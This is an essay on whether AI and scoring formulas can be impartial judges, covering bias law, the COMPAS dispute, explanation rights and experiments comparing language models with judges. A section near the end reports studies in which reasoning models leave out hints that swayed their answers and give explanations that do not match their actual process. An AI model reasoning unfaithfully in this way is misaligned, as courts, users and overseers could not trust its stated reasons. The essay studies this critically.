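One reason for the rule is to avoid mistakes. Bias is hard to detect, even for the person who has it, so a court that had to prove what the magistrates were thinking would miss many biased decisions. It is safer to quash every decision made in suspicious circumstances. Another reason is that McCarthy had to pay the fine and live with the conviction. He could not see into the room, and it was unreasonable to expect him to trust the magistrates to be honest when his opponent's solicitor was in there with them.

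If McCarthy had a perfectly reliable recording of the magistrates' thoughts, and it showed that the clerk had no influence, it is unclear what he could still complain about. This suggests that an appearance of impartiality matters because people usually cannot check whether a decider is impartial, and we owe them another reason for confidence. If so, the appearance should matter less for deciders that people can inspect thoroughly, and more for those whose workings are secret.

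Many people who lose in court think the judge was biased, so the loser's opinion cannot be the test of bias. In *Porter v Magill* (2001), the House of Lords held that English courts should ask whether a fair-minded and informed observer would conclude that there was a real possibility of bias. Shirley Porter, the leader of Westminster City Council, had promoted the sale of council homes in marginal wards to gain Conservative votes. John Magill, the auditor, announced his provisional findings against her at a press conference and later held her liable for millions of pounds. She argued that the press conference showed he had made up his mind. The Lords thought the press conference was a mistake, but that it would not lead such an observer to see a real possibility of bias.

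Judges have to work out what the imaginary observer would think, but the test does exclude some reactions to machines. A fair-minded and well-informed person would not distrust a formula merely because it runs on a computer, or trust it in the belief that computers are objective.

### Who builds and buys the machine

English law is particularly strict about judges' financial interests. In 1852 the House of Lords set aside a ruling by Lord Cottenham, the Lord Chancellor, because he owned shares in the canal company that had won the case, although nobody supposed that the shares had influenced him. A formula has no interests of its own, but if the canal company had written the formula that decided the case, an informed observer would surely see a real possibility of bias. To apply the test sensibly, we have to consider the people who shaped the decider as well as the decider itself.

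People who judge machines by their lack of motives can easily forget that a machine can still serve the motives of whoever installs it. *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies in which consumers rated AI more favourably than humans at enforcing moral rules that someone else had already settled, because they did not suspect the AI of ulterior motives. The paper mentions Volkswagen's cheating on emissions rules as an example of how greed corrupts humans in this role. But Volkswagen cheated by installing software that recognised when a car was undergoing an official test and cut its emissions only then.

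This problem is likely to arise in private arbitration, where the parties agree to accept the decision of someone other than a court. In *We Built Judge.AI. And You Should Buy It*, Gandall, Kieffaber and McLaren (2025) promote their own AI arbitrator, Arbitrus. They call it "Corporate America's dream" and claim it already performs as well as human arbitrators and reduces the cost of a dispute from $100,000 to $10,000. The American Arbitration Association has also developed an AI platform, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* (2026).

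An employer's contracts might send every dispute with its staff to an AI arbitrator. The employer may have hundreds of cases, while each worker probably has only one, so a supplier that wants to keep the employer's business has a reason to please it. Human arbitrators who depend on repeat business face the same temptation, but each decides separately whether to give in, and some will refuse. The AI's supplier could favour the employer in every case with one adjustment to the program.

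Mystal (2026), in *What Happens When ‘Your Honor’ Is a Robot?*, argues that most AI for the courts is being designed by businesspeople who want profits rather than justice. He adds that outsiders cannot inspect these products, so nobody can examine their reasoning on appeal, but the owners can secretly alter a system when they dislike its results. The article is a polemic and does not describe every system, since a government can build and publish its own. His point about secrecy is still strong, because the test requires only a real possibility of bias, and an observer who knows that a company with a stake in the results can secretly change the program has good reason to see one.

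In a criminal court, the state both prosecutes the woman and pays for the formula, but it also pays the magistrate, so this alone cannot show bias. We trust the magistrate partly because ministers cannot easily dismiss her or cut her salary after a decision they dislike. Unless something prevented it, a ministry could change the formula's points right after an embarrassing release. A court could give the formula similar protection by publishing it, fixing it for a set period, and requiring an independent body to approve changes. An observer might well then see less risk of bias in the formula than in the magistrate. Without these protections, the woman has much the same complaint as McCarthy, even if detaining her was correct.

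### Trust in numbers

The historian Theodore Porter argued in *Trust in Numbers* (1995) that institutions rely so heavily on figures because numbers substitute for trust. Unelected officials whose judgment is not much respected are vulnerable to the charge that they decided arbitrarily or helped their friends. If they follow a calculation, they can say that anyone else would have got the same result. In one of Porter's examples, the US Army Corps of Engineers developed strict methods for calculating the costs and benefits of its dams and harbours, partly because rival agencies and other powerful opponents kept challenging its projects in Congress. French state engineers, who belonged to a secure and prestigious elite, could rely more openly on their own judgment.

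If Porter is right, courts and agencies may adopt a formula mainly because it protects them from criticism. A magistrate who releases a man on her own judgment is in trouble if he attacks someone, but if she followed a low risk score, she can blame the score. Rules and calculations can still restrain favouritism, and they give outsiders something to check. But an institution that wants protection from criticism may be reluctant to draw attention to the choices behind the numbers.

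In *The Algorithmic Blind Spot*, Karthikeyan and Boudourides (2026) use the term "tech-washing" for the way discriminatory practices can gain respectability from the language of data and models. Coan and Surden (2025) link the apparent neutrality of language models' legal analysis to an older hope. Since at least the time of the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham (1748–1832), some lawyers have wanted to make the law so clear and predictable that a judge's own views would hardly matter.

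The hope that language models will make judging more objective is most tempting when a judge wants to know what a word ordinarily means. One American appeal judge asked a model whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping" under an insurance policy. He disclosed this, and the question did not determine the result. Pruss and Allen, in *Against AI Jurisprudence*, reject the claim that using models in this way has that effect. The claim is open to doubt because a person has to choose which model to use, how to phrase the question, and what to do if another phrasing gives a different answer.

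A scoring formula contains choices of this kind too. Susienka gives the example of a bank that designs a credit score to avoid risky loans, even if it turns away many people who would have repaid. The score also reflects how the bank weighs making bad loans against refusing good ones, though it may look like a neutral measurement of the applicants.

The same is true of detention. Suppose the formula correctly estimates that the woman has a 60% chance of committing another crime before her trial. If the court thinks that detaining someone who would have caused no trouble is exactly as bad as releasing someone who reoffends, it should detain anyone whose chance is above 50%. If it thinks that needless detention is four times as bad, it should detain only those above 80%, the point at which the expected harms of detention and release are equal. The woman would therefore be detained under the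 first policy but released under the second. Statistics about defendants cannot settle which policy is right, and someone who sees only "high risk" on her file will not know that anyone had to choose between them.

### Error rates and the COMPAS dispute

Another hidden choice concerns how mistakes fall on different groups. Suppose a score labels some defendants as high risk, and we follow 1,000 defendants from each of two groups. Half of Group A and a fifth of Group B reoffend. The score seems to treat the groups identically, because in each group it flags 70% of the people who go on to reoffend, and 70% of the people it flags do reoffend.

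| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Reoffenders flagged as high risk | 350 | 140 |
| Everyone flagged as high risk | 500 | 200 |
| Non-reoffenders flagged by mistake | 150 of 500 (30%) | 60 of 800 (7.5%) |

A person in Group A who would not have reoffended is four times as likely to be on the wrong list as a similar person in Group B. Nobody has to be prejudiced for this to happen. It follows from the different rates of reoffending, as the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed in 2017 with a general formula:

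F = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − V) / V] × S

Here *F* is the share of non-reoffenders whom the score flags by mistake, *p* is the group's rate of reoffending, *V* is the share of flagged people who reoffend, and *S* is the share of reoffenders whom the score catches. Correctly flagged people make up *p* × *S* of the group. The ratio of mistaken to correct flags is (1 − *V*) / *V*, so mistakenly flagged people make up *p* × *S* × (1 − *V*) / *V* of the group. Dividing this by 1 − *p*, the share who do not reoffend, gives the formula for *F*. If two groups have the same *V* and *S* but different *p*, *F* must differ too, unless the score never flags anyone by mistake.

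The court could equalise the two groups' rates of mistaken flags, but it would have to give up something else. Lowering Group A's rate to 7.5% while keeping its flags equally reliable would mean catching only 17.5% of the group's reoffenders, instead of 70%. If the court instead let Group B's rate rise to 30%, it would flag 240 people in that group who would not reoffend, and only 37% of everyone it flagged in the group would reoffend.

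This arithmetic lay behind the best-known dispute about a risk score. COMPAS, made by a company then called Northpointe, predicts whether defendants will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida. Among those who did not reoffend within two years, 44.9% of Black defendants but only 23.5% of white defendants had received a medium or high score. Northpointe replied that these scores meant much the same for both groups, since 63% of the Black defendants who received them and 59% of the white ones did reoffend. Both sides' figures were correct. The recorded rates of reoffending were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants, and 72% of Black reoffenders and 52% of white ones had received a medium or high score. With these numbers, Chouldechova's formula gives mistaken-flag rates of about 44%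 for Black defendants and 23% for white defendants.

ProPublica asked what happens to people who would not have reoffended, while Northpointe asked how much a judge can rely on a high score. Neither question is clearly wrong. A Black defendant who would not have reoffended can fairly say that he faced a greater risk of a high score because of what other people did. But a court that gave him a lower score for the same risk would have to explain this to a white defendant with the same record. More data would not have settled the dispute, because it is about what due weight and consistency require.

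ProPublica's figures describe scores, which judges did not have to follow. Some critics overstate the scores' effects, as Karthikeyan and Boudourides do when they write that the errors translate into longer sentences and harsher bail conditions. Dyevre's *Man and Machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in judicial decisions, concludes that such tools have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

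A magistrate with the same record of right and wrong predictions would make the same unequal errors, so these errors are not an objection to non-human deciders as such. But the example shows that a formula can have no stake in the outcome and be entirely consistent, yet still reflect a controversial view of fairness. The magistrate's judgments may reflect such a view too, but hardly anyone mistakes them for mathematical results.

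The recorded rates may themselves reflect injustice. Police can only arrest people where they patrol, so two groups that commit the same crimes can have different records. Loi, Di Bello and Cangiotti (2025), in *Evidence Without Injustice*, argue that fairness also depends on why evidence is informative. They compare software that uses old crime records to predict where police should patrol with evenly spaced cameras that help police respond to reported crimes. Both may send more officers to poor minority districts, and both may make mistakes at the same rate. But in a society without segregation or neglect, the cameras would still help to identify offenders, while most of the old records would be of little use because crime would be spread more evenly. Records from a busy station would still be useful, since crowds attract pickpockets anywhere. Loi and colleagues conclude that we should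 be more cautious about punishing or detaining people on evidence that depends on injustice.

By this test, the points for the woman's missed court date might be acceptable if people who miss one date would tend to miss another in any society. Points for an unstable address might be unacceptable if unstable addresses predict trouble mainly where housing is unjustly distributed. The test is hard to apply because we have to guess how people would behave in a society that has never existed. It applies equally to a magistrate who reads the same address in the same file.

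### What people prefer

People may want more from a decider than impartiality, and so prefer a human even when they think a machine would be more impartial. *Artificial Intelligence Can't Be Charmed* (Claudy, Aquino and Graso, 2022) tested this in three studies with online volunteers. In the first, 118 people imagined applying for jobs at two companies, one where an experienced manager chose whom to hire and one where an AI did. On a scale from −10 (the human is more impartial) to +10 (the AI is more impartial), the average answer was 4.18, yet 76.7% chose the manager. One participant complained that a machine "doesn't take into account my charm", and participants also thought the manager gave them a better chance of getting the job.

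In the second study, 369 people learned which way a human decider was biased in decisions about hiring, dismissal, university admission and a bank loan. When the bias was in their favour, 63% chose the human over an impartial AI, compared with only 19% when it was against them. In the third study, 318 people imagined being shop managers who were either respected or looked down on by others in their profession. Only 19.3% of the respected managers wanted an AI to interview them for a new job, compared with 41.4% of those looked down on. Claudy and colleagues say the preference for human deciders reverses when bias becomes salient, but most people in even the third study's low-status group still chose the human.

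These decisions were imaginary, so participants had nothing at stake. Participants in the second study were also told that the program ignored race, gender, age and class, so the study measured how much they wanted impartiality, not whether they would believe a real company that claimed to offer it. The results still show that people sometimes prefer a human decider because they want to be favoured. A respected applicant, for example, may object to the AI because it would take away an unfair advantage.

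One group in the second study knew that the human was biased but not in which direction, and 63% of them chose the AI. Their position is the closest to that of the fair-minded observer, who does not know whether she would gain or lose. But the observer must also be informed, and these participants knew only what the experimenters had told them about the program.

Criminal cases may be different from job applications. *Judges versus artificial intelligence in juror decision-making in criminal trials* describes two experiments in which a human judge and an AI reached conflicting judgments. Participants were about as likely to defer to the AI as to the judge. One explanation the paper offers is that people especially value objectivity in criminal trials and expect it from AI. However, some other experiments on criminal trials found that people avoided algorithms.

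### Language models and human judges

Experiments on judges suggest that human impartiality has limits even when nobody has a stake. Spamann and Klöhn (2016), in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, gave 31 American federal judges an appeal in an international war crimes case. They varied whether a weak precedent (an earlier decision on a similar point) supported the lower court, and whether the defendant's legally irrelevant characteristics were sympathetic or unsympathetic. The precedent had no detectable effect, although law professors had predicted that it would matter more than the defendant's characteristics. The rates at which the judges upheld the lower court's decision differed by 45 percent between the two defendants. In their written reasons, the judges discussed the precedent and never mentioned the defendants' characteristics.

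*Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision Making* (2024) reports that, unlike the judges, 91 students at elite American law schools who were given the same materials followed the law and ignored sympathy. Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, then gave the case to the language model GPT-4o. As with the students, the precedent strongly affected its decisions and the defendant's characteristics did not. Posner and Saran tried to make it decide more like the judges by telling it to consider sympathy, or to predict how a panel of judges would rule, but the model dismissed the sympathetic facts as legally irrelevant.

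The machine seems to have done better, since the judges were swayed by something that should not have counted, but Posner and Saran disagree. In *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), a summary of their paper that another language model wrote and they lightly edited, they suggest that experienced judges know when following precedent strictly would be unjust. They therefore see what was called bias in the student experiment as part of good judgment. In the terms used above, the question is whether the judges were prejudiced or were giving the defendant's character its due weight.

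The judges' written reasons count against Posner and Saran. None of the judges cited the defendant's character as a reason, though they could have if they believed it was a good one. Posner answers that there is always a gap between the official story judges tell in their opinions and how they really decide, and that language models learn only the official story. That may be true, but nobody can challenge on appeal a consideration that judges will not admit to using. The experiment also had only 31 judges, and its result may not hold for other kinds of case. When Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, gave 61 federal judges a car accident case, they found no effect of sympathy and at best weak evidence that the law mattered.

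In a lecture in April 2026, Posner described a further experiment, on how courts decide which jurisdiction's law applies to a dispute. The human judges reached inconsistent results and sometimes made mistakes about the facts or the law, while the AI models applied the rules without error. He was not reassured, and asked his audience whether they would want law students as judges. The University of Chicago Law School also reports that he said he would rather have a human than a language model toss the coin in an evenly balanced case, because people could then argue about it. The example is odd, because a coin toss is no more open to argument when a human makes it, and people can argue about a model's decision too.

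Katz and Zamir (2026), in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, offer better evidence that language models have trouble giving competing considerations due weight. They compared three models with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges, in six experiments that produced about 50,000 decisions. Each case set a legal rule against the justice of the particular situation. The human participants balanced the two, but the models, when told to follow one, largely ignored the other. Telling the models to consider sympathy made them somewhat less rigid, but still far more rigid than people. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and later ones may do better. If they do not, whoever writes a model's instructions largely decides how much mercy every defendant receives, and an observer would want to know who that is.

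Katz and Zamir also found that the models varied much less than people did, and several other studies found the same. But a consistent model can still be prejudiced. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) uses the average sentence that a group of judges would give as a rough standard of correctness, and finds that every model it tested came closer to that average than the judges did. If all the judges added six months for foreign defendants, however, the average would include those six months, and a model that matched it would get a perfect score. *LLMs as Simulated Jurors* finds that models convicted less often than human mock jurors, in 21% of cases compared with 49%. The models also showed the same bias against white defendants as the human jurors.

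### Measuring and correcting partiality

The best reply to all this is that people can find and correct a machine's partiality more easily than a magistrate's. We know about most of the biases above because researchers gave models or people pairs of cases that differed in only one respect. This is difficult to do with a magistrate. She would notice if the same burglary came before her twice with a different name on the file, and she hears too few cases for anyone to rule out chance as the cause of a small difference. An auditor can give a language model the woman's file ten thousand times, changing only her name, her address or her accent as the police transcribed it, and count how often the order changes.

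Such tests can reveal things that nobody would notice in a single case. In 2024 Valentin Hofmann and colleagues gave several language models statements in African American English and in standard American English. The models were more likely to convict speakers of African American English of a crime and to recommend the death penalty for them. When the researchers asked directly about African Americans, the more recent models gave quite favourable answers. A judge who spoke fairly in public but was harsher to people with a certain accent might go unnoticed for decades. *Generative Gap Filling* adds that people can measure how uncertain a model is about a legal question, so a court could learn when to be sceptical of it.

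Correcting the formula also helps every defendant. If the court finds that the formula gives too many points for an unstable address, it can change one number, and the change takes effect the next day. Training a thousand magistrates to overcome a prejudice, by contrast, takes years and may not work.

But a bias can be hard to remove even after it has been measured. Karthikeyan and Boudourides explain that taking race or sex out of the data often fails because a program can infer them from other information. Amazon built a recruiting program that learned from its past hiring, mostly of men, and marked down applicants from women's colleges. The company eventually abandoned it. One could count this in favor of the reply, because the program exposed a pattern in the company's own records. But it also shows that even a company with plenty of engineers and money could not rely on a simple repair.

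An auditor also has to decide what to measure. In the example of Groups A and B, she could correctly report that the score is equally reliable for both groups or that it wrongly flags one group four times as often. A correction to the model reaches every defendant at once, but so does an undetected fault. A man who comes before a prejudiced magistrate may do better on appeal, but if every court in the country uses the same prejudiced model, he will face the same prejudice in all of them.

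Even so, a published audit could give the woman a way to check how the decision was made, which McCarthy never had. But if the company that sells the formula is the only one allowed to test it, a fair-minded observer will learn little from the results.

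## Giving reasons to the person affected

Even if an audit shows that the scoring formula treats everyone alike, the woman in the detention case may want to know why she was detained. If the court refuses to tell her, she may feel wronged even though the order is correct. But someone who asks "why?" may want any of several things, and a machine can supply some more easily than others.

### Causes, justifications and held reasons

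A *cause* of a decision is whatever made it come out as it did. A *justification* is a consideration that counts in favour of the decision, whether or not the decider thought of it. A *held reason* is a justification that the decider accepts, acts on and is willing to give to others.

If a magistrate detains a woman because she missed a court date, and tells her so, the missed date is the justification for the order, its cause, and the magistrate's held reason. These three can also differ. If the magistrate detains her out of spite when her file contains a justification, his grudge causes the order, and the justification is not his held reason. If a judge is harsher because he has missed lunch, his hunger causes the harshness but does not justify it.

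Suppose the court tells the woman that she scored nine points and that it detains anyone with more than seven. This tells her what led to her detention, but it justifies the order only if there is a good reason to detain people with high scores, such as that they often fail to return for trial. The officials who adopted the formula may have such a reason, but the formula itself cannot.

Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, adds that what makes an explanation good depends on who wants it and why. Someone who wants to copy his Lego model needs to know how he built it, not why he likes castles. An engineer repairing the formula needs a causal explanation, but the woman may want to know what to argue on appeal, or whether the court had the right to lock her up.

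### Explanations for planning and contesting

The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh argues in *The Right to Explanation* (2022) that people need explanations to look after their own interests. She begins with Josef K., the hero of Kafka's novel *The Trial*, whom the authorities arrest and execute without ever telling him the charge. She sees a milder version of his situation in Washington, D.C., where the school system used a secret and complicated model to help decide which teachers to dismiss. The teachers could find nobody to explain the results. One of them, Sarah Bax, asked how officials could justify judging people by a measure they could not explain.

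Vredenburgh's argument goes roughly as follows:

1. People have a strong interest in *informed self-advocacy*, which means being able to influence the rules they live under, plan around them, and challenge decisions that misapply them.
2. An institution with power over people who cannot avoid it is fair and legitimate only if they can do these things.
3. Secret or very complicated rules threaten this ability, and people need explanations to protect it.
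4. Institutions can provide suitable explanations at a tolerable cost.
5. So people have a right to explanations from such institutions.

People need different information to plan for a future decision than to contest a past one. Someone who hopes to get a loan next year needs to know about causes, such as which habits make people more likely to repay. Someone who wants to contest a refusal needs to know the rule and its supposed justification. For example, a job applicant may discover that an employer rejected her because of her credit score. She cannot object that the score is a poor measure of trustworthiness unless she knows that the employer used it to judge that.

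Rubel, Castro and Pham's *What We Informationally Owe Each Other* describes someone who was given even less information. Carmen Arroyo wanted her son Mikhail to move in with her after an accident left him unable to walk or speak. A screening company's program reported that he had a disqualifying criminal record, and the manager of her building turned him away. The report did not include the alleged offense, its date or the outcome of the case. Mikhail had no criminal convictions, but Arroyo could not contest the report because even the manager did not know what was in it.

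The program may have misjudged Mikhail, so his case does not fit the equal-outcome comparison. But a tenant it had correctly refused would have been just as unable to check the decision. People need explanations partly because they cannot tell in advance whether a decision about them is correct, so they need them even if the decider hardly ever makes mistakes.

However, Vredenburgh does not think people usually need to know a decider's held reasons. A general description of the rules and their justification is often enough, especially if people can get free help from an expert. In the Robodebt scheme, once campaigners had publicised the averaging method, people could see what was wrong with their own debts without knowing how the program handled their files. On this view, a court that publishes and defends its formula could do better than one whose magistrates have unpredictable habits. Language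 models are a harder case, because when a decision can do someone serious harm, Vredenburgh would rule out any procedure so opaque that people have no chance to learn how to comply with the rules.

In *Explanation and The Right to Explanation* (2023), the philosopher Elanor Taylor argues that automated systems can't easily, and perhaps can't ever, give people what they want from an explanation. She recommends judging the systems by their outcomes instead. This might suit a regulator who has to choose between two systems, but it would not help someone prepare an appeal, because a system with excellent results overall could still have made a mistake in that person's case.

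### Explanations to the public

Lazar argues that people who govern also owe explanations to the whole political community, whether or not the person affected wants one. By *governing* he means settling, carrying out and enforcing the norms by which an institution works. This power is in tension with people's freedom, their equality and their ability to rule themselves together, so whoever holds it must follow fair procedures and have the authority to use it. He adds a *publicity requirement* that reasonably competent members of the community must be able to find out that both conditions hold, which they can do only if the powerful explain their decisions.

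One of his examples is the company that made the COMPAS risk score. Its chief executive could tell the engineers to favour one understanding of fairness over another, and so influence bail decisions in dozens of places. Previously nobody could have done this without going through legislatures and courts. Even a defendant who learned exactly how the program calculated his score would not learn that anyone had made this choice.

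Two imaginary courts show how Lazar's duty differs from Vredenburgh's right. The first fully explains the woman's detention to her but forbids her to repeat the explanation. She can plan her appeal, but her neighbours don't know how the court uses its power. The second publishes everything about its formula but tells the woman only that she is detained. Her neighbours can judge the system, but she may not know which item in her file to dispute. Both courts seem to be at fault, and Lazar regards the two arguments as complementary.

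According to *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024), Lazar thinks that computer systems that govern us must reveal their rules, use suitable data as evidence, be robust, and be able to make the right decisions for the right reasons. The last requirement seems to go beyond justification, because a court could show that all the formula's results were defensible without showing that it produced any of them for the right reasons. If the public also needs decisions to be made for the right reasons, we have to ask whether a machine can hold reasons at all.

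### Ebrahimi Afrouzi's argument

Ebrahimi Afrouzi, whose Martian judge could only describe arrangements of particles, believes that no machine of the present kind can have them. His argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. In any desirable legal system, a valid judgment must be based on something that at least purports to justify it, such as a rule or a precedent.
2. An AI system bases its output on correlations, such as patterns in legal texts.
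3. A correlation does not even purport to justify an order.
4. So an AI system cannot give a valid judgment, even if it predicts perfectly what a good judge would have written.

He illustrates the second and third premises with a "syntax monster", which knows the statistical patterns in all existing texts and can predict every word a human judge will write. If Tom, the debtor in the Martian's case, asks the monster why he must pay, it can only tell him which strings of letters tend to follow which others. This would not matter if the monster replaced an economist who forecasts prices, because a forecast needs only correlations. But a judge tells people what they must do, and Tom could reasonably laugh at an order based only on such patterns and walk out.

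The argument does not depend on machines being unconscious or failing to understand what they write. Its standard for human judges is low. A judge who applies a rule mechanically meets it, because "there is a rule" is the right kind of answer even when the rule is bad.

The law professor Eugene Volokh would assess an AI judge by the arguments it writes, not by how it reached its decision. If they are as persuasive as a good judge's, he sees little reason to prefer the human. Ebrahimi Afrouzi replies that anybody could add arguments to an order afterwards, but that would not make them the basis for the order. He also points out that a hard case may have no right answer until a proper process settles one, so we could not excuse an improper process by saying it had found the right answer. This is a strong reply, but it works only for hard cases. If the file clearly supports detention, a good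 argument added later does show that the order was right, and the person detained can complain only about the basis for it.

It is unclear how much holding a reason matters by itself. Ebrahimi Afrouzi accepts that even a tyrant's whims meet his standard, since "because I wish it" is an attempt at justification, though usually a terrible one. A tyrant who jailed the woman on a whim could therefore meet the standard, while an accurate machine that released her would fail it. Ebrahimi Afrouzi could correctly reply that the tyrant fails other standards, but that suggests a held reason is worth having mainly when it is also a fairly good one.

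The argument also applies more clearly to the language model than to the formula. Ebrahimi Afrouzi says that the law decides who must stop at a traffic light, and that the light is merely something the law refers to. If parliament passed an act that required detention above seven points, one could likewise say that the program only counted the points and that the act was the basis of the order. He might disagree, because he thinks his argument counts against payment orders that a judge copies from software.

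### Hunches and written reasoning

In 1929 Joseph Hutcheson, an American federal judge, admitted that in difficult cases he waited for a hunch and worked out the justification afterwards. If many judges do this, human judgments may not rest on the reasons they state either. Ebrahimi Afrouzi replies that if judges never act on reasons, this counts against human courts too, but it does not make machines acceptable. This is true, but we need courts of some kind, and a standard that no judge meets cannot help us choose between human courts and machines.

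A better reply is that a judge who has a hunch must still find a legal justification for it. Judges sometimes say that an opinion "won't write", meaning that they tried to justify a result, failed and changed their minds. If a reason could have changed the result in this way, it is part of the basis for the decision, even if the hunch came first. Some judges, however, would make the same order whatever the law said, and their reasons are not part of the basis for their decisions.

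We can ask the same question about machines. Since late 2024, companies have been selling *reasoning models*, language models that write out their working at length before they answer. They are trained to solve problems correctly as well as to predict text. Suppose one writes that the law allows detention only if no milder measure would do and that an electronic tag would be enough, then orders the woman's release. If someone deletes the passage about the tag and the model then orders detention, the passage affected the result.

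Ebrahimi Afrouzi would answer that the model is still only finding correlations, but one could equally say that a judge is only neurons firing. He rejects that comparison because he thinks normative reasoning is not reducible to events in the brain, whereas an algorithm is reducible to events in a circuit. Many philosophers would agree with him about the brain, but this claim is disputed, and his argument was supposed to make no assumptions about how brains work. Without that claim, he has to show that the model's written reasoning does not influence its answers in the way a judge's reasons influence hers, and people can test this.

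### Tests of stated reasoning

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions, then asked the same questions with a hint added, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a particular answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it only 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39%. Claude's reasoning was longer on average when it left out the hint than when it mentioned it, so length is not a sign that the reasoning is complete.

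Iván Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for the same fault without planting hints. They asked models whether one thing was larger or later than another, then reversed the question. Models sometimes answered yes to both and gave a plausible argument each time. By their measure, this kind of rationalisation affected 13% of question pairs for GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, but only 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it wrote out its reasoning first. A single rate of honesty for Claude 3.7 Sonnet would therefore be misleading, because it looks very unreliable on the test with planted hints and almost perfect on this one.

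In another study from 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, added 36 and 59. One set of internal features estimated the total while another worked out its last digit. But when the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the school method of carrying the one. That explanation justified the answer, 95, but did not describe how the model had reached it.

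METR, which tests AI systems, reported a more encouraging result in August 2025. When a hint was too complicated for a model to use without working through it, the model's written reasoning nearly always showed that it had used the hint. Deciding whether to detain someone may require more of this working through than answering a quiz question does. Newer models may also behave differently, and none of these experiments involved real litigants.

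Suppose, though, that a police officer has written "expect detention" at the top of the woman's file. The note influences the language model, which orders detention and writes three pages about her missed court date without mentioning the note. Her lawyer proves that she missed the date because her son was in hospital. If the missed date was the basis of the order, this should be enough to free her. But if the real cause was the note, the model might order detention again and give a different reason, because the lawyer's proof does not address the note.

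An appeal judge can still check whether the three pages justify detention, just as she could check a dishonest barrister's argument. But the court should present them to the woman as an argument for the order, not as an account of how the model reached it. If the woman wants to know what caused the decision, her lawyer would learn more by removing the officer's note and running the file through the model again.

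### Huq's reply

Human explanations are often no more reliable. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported asking shoppers to choose the best of four pairs of stockings. The pairs were identical, but shoppers strongly favoured the one on the far right. None mentioned the pair's position when explaining their choice, and nearly all denied that it could have mattered. The federal judges who were swayed by a defendant's character but wrote only about precedent may also have believed the reasons they gave.

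Huq argues that human minds are as opaque as machines, though in different ways. Scientists have no accepted theory of how the brain produces a decision, and people often cannot explain how they reached their own conclusions. Machines can also be easier to study. Engineers can choose a simpler design, keep a record that nobody can secretly alter, or change one input at a time to see how it affects the result. This takes special skills, but courts have also had to develop elaborate rules for assessing human testimony.

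Huq adds that the state often gives no reasons. A trial judge may reject a lawyer's objection without explanation, the US Supreme Court turns away most cases without saying why, and legislatures change people's lives through statutes that need not contain any justification. He also thinks machine decisions have reasons behind them, which the designers supplied when they chose the data and the goal.

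People are not entitled to reasons for everything, as these examples show, but most of the examples differ from detention. When the Supreme Court refuses to hear a case, it usually leaves in place a decision that another court has explained. A statute is not a decision about one person. Juries are a harder example, because in many countries they can send someone to prison without giving reasons. Ebrahimi Afrouzi admits that this is a powerful objection to his view. He suggests that each juror may have a proper reason for her vote even though it stays secret, but concedes that he might have to limit his argument to trials without juries. But if secret reasons are good enough, it cannot be because they help the accused, who never hears them.

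The best answer to Huq's point about opacity is that a human decider can take questions and stand by her answers. Huq accepts that people often remember enough to explain a decision later, although they may lie. Suppose the woman's lawyer asks the magistrate whether she would still order detention if the hospital confirmed his client's story. The magistrate says no, and the lawyer hands her a letter from the hospital. Even if hunger or a hunch caused the original order, she must now release the woman or take back her answer in front of everyone who heard it. Her answer is therefore useful to the woman as a commitment, as well as evidence of what the magistrate was thinking.

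A language model can answer the same question, and its answer is easier to test than the magistrate's because the lawyer can add the letter to the file and check. But Keshet's remark about commitments suggests that a model with no record of the conversation may later act inconsistently with its answer. The court could make up for this by recording the model's answers and treating them as binding. The court would then be committed to the reasons, and an official would have to understand them well enough to notice when they no longer applied.

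Huq's reply is strongest for the scoring formula. If the court publishes the formula, the woman's lawyer can see that the missed date added two of her nine points and that she would go free without them. No magistrate could explain a decision so precisely. But if the lawyer asks why the formula ignores the hospital, only its designers can answer, and they may never have thought about it. If a magistrate is asked the same question and realises she has no good answer, she can release the woman that day.

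## Being heard and judged as an individual

A magistrate can change her mind about an arrested woman only if she learns something that is not in the file. Someone detained because of a formula might complain that she was judged by what other people have done, that nobody listened to her, or that nobody could show her mercy. People often make these complaints together, because someone who speaks in court usually wants to show that her case is unusual and may also hope for pity. But a court could address one complaint without addressing the others. For example, a magistrate might listen to the woman for an hour and then apply a rule that makes everything she said irrelevant.

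### Generalising about people

The scoring formula adds two points for a missed court date because past defendants who missed one date were more likely to miss another. The woman could object that she is not one of those people.

The American legal philosopher Frederick Schauer argued in *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003) that generalising cannot be wrong in itself, because every judgment involves it. A magistrate who trusts a woman because she has a steady job relies on a belief about people with steady jobs. Even an eyewitness is useful only because people who see something from close by, in good light, are usually right about it. Schauer also discusses the rule that made airline pilots retire at a fixed age. Some older pilots are fit to fly, but an airline that tested each of them would still be generalising about how people with certain test results fly. Schauer would judge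 a generalisation by whether it is accurate enough for its purpose and whether a finer one would be worth the trouble.

If Schauer is right, treating someone as an individual cannot mean avoiding generalisations. The philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen suggests it means using all relevant information that is reasonably available, statistical or not. A formula that counts five items and ignores the rest of the file fails this test, as does a magistrate who reads only the first page.

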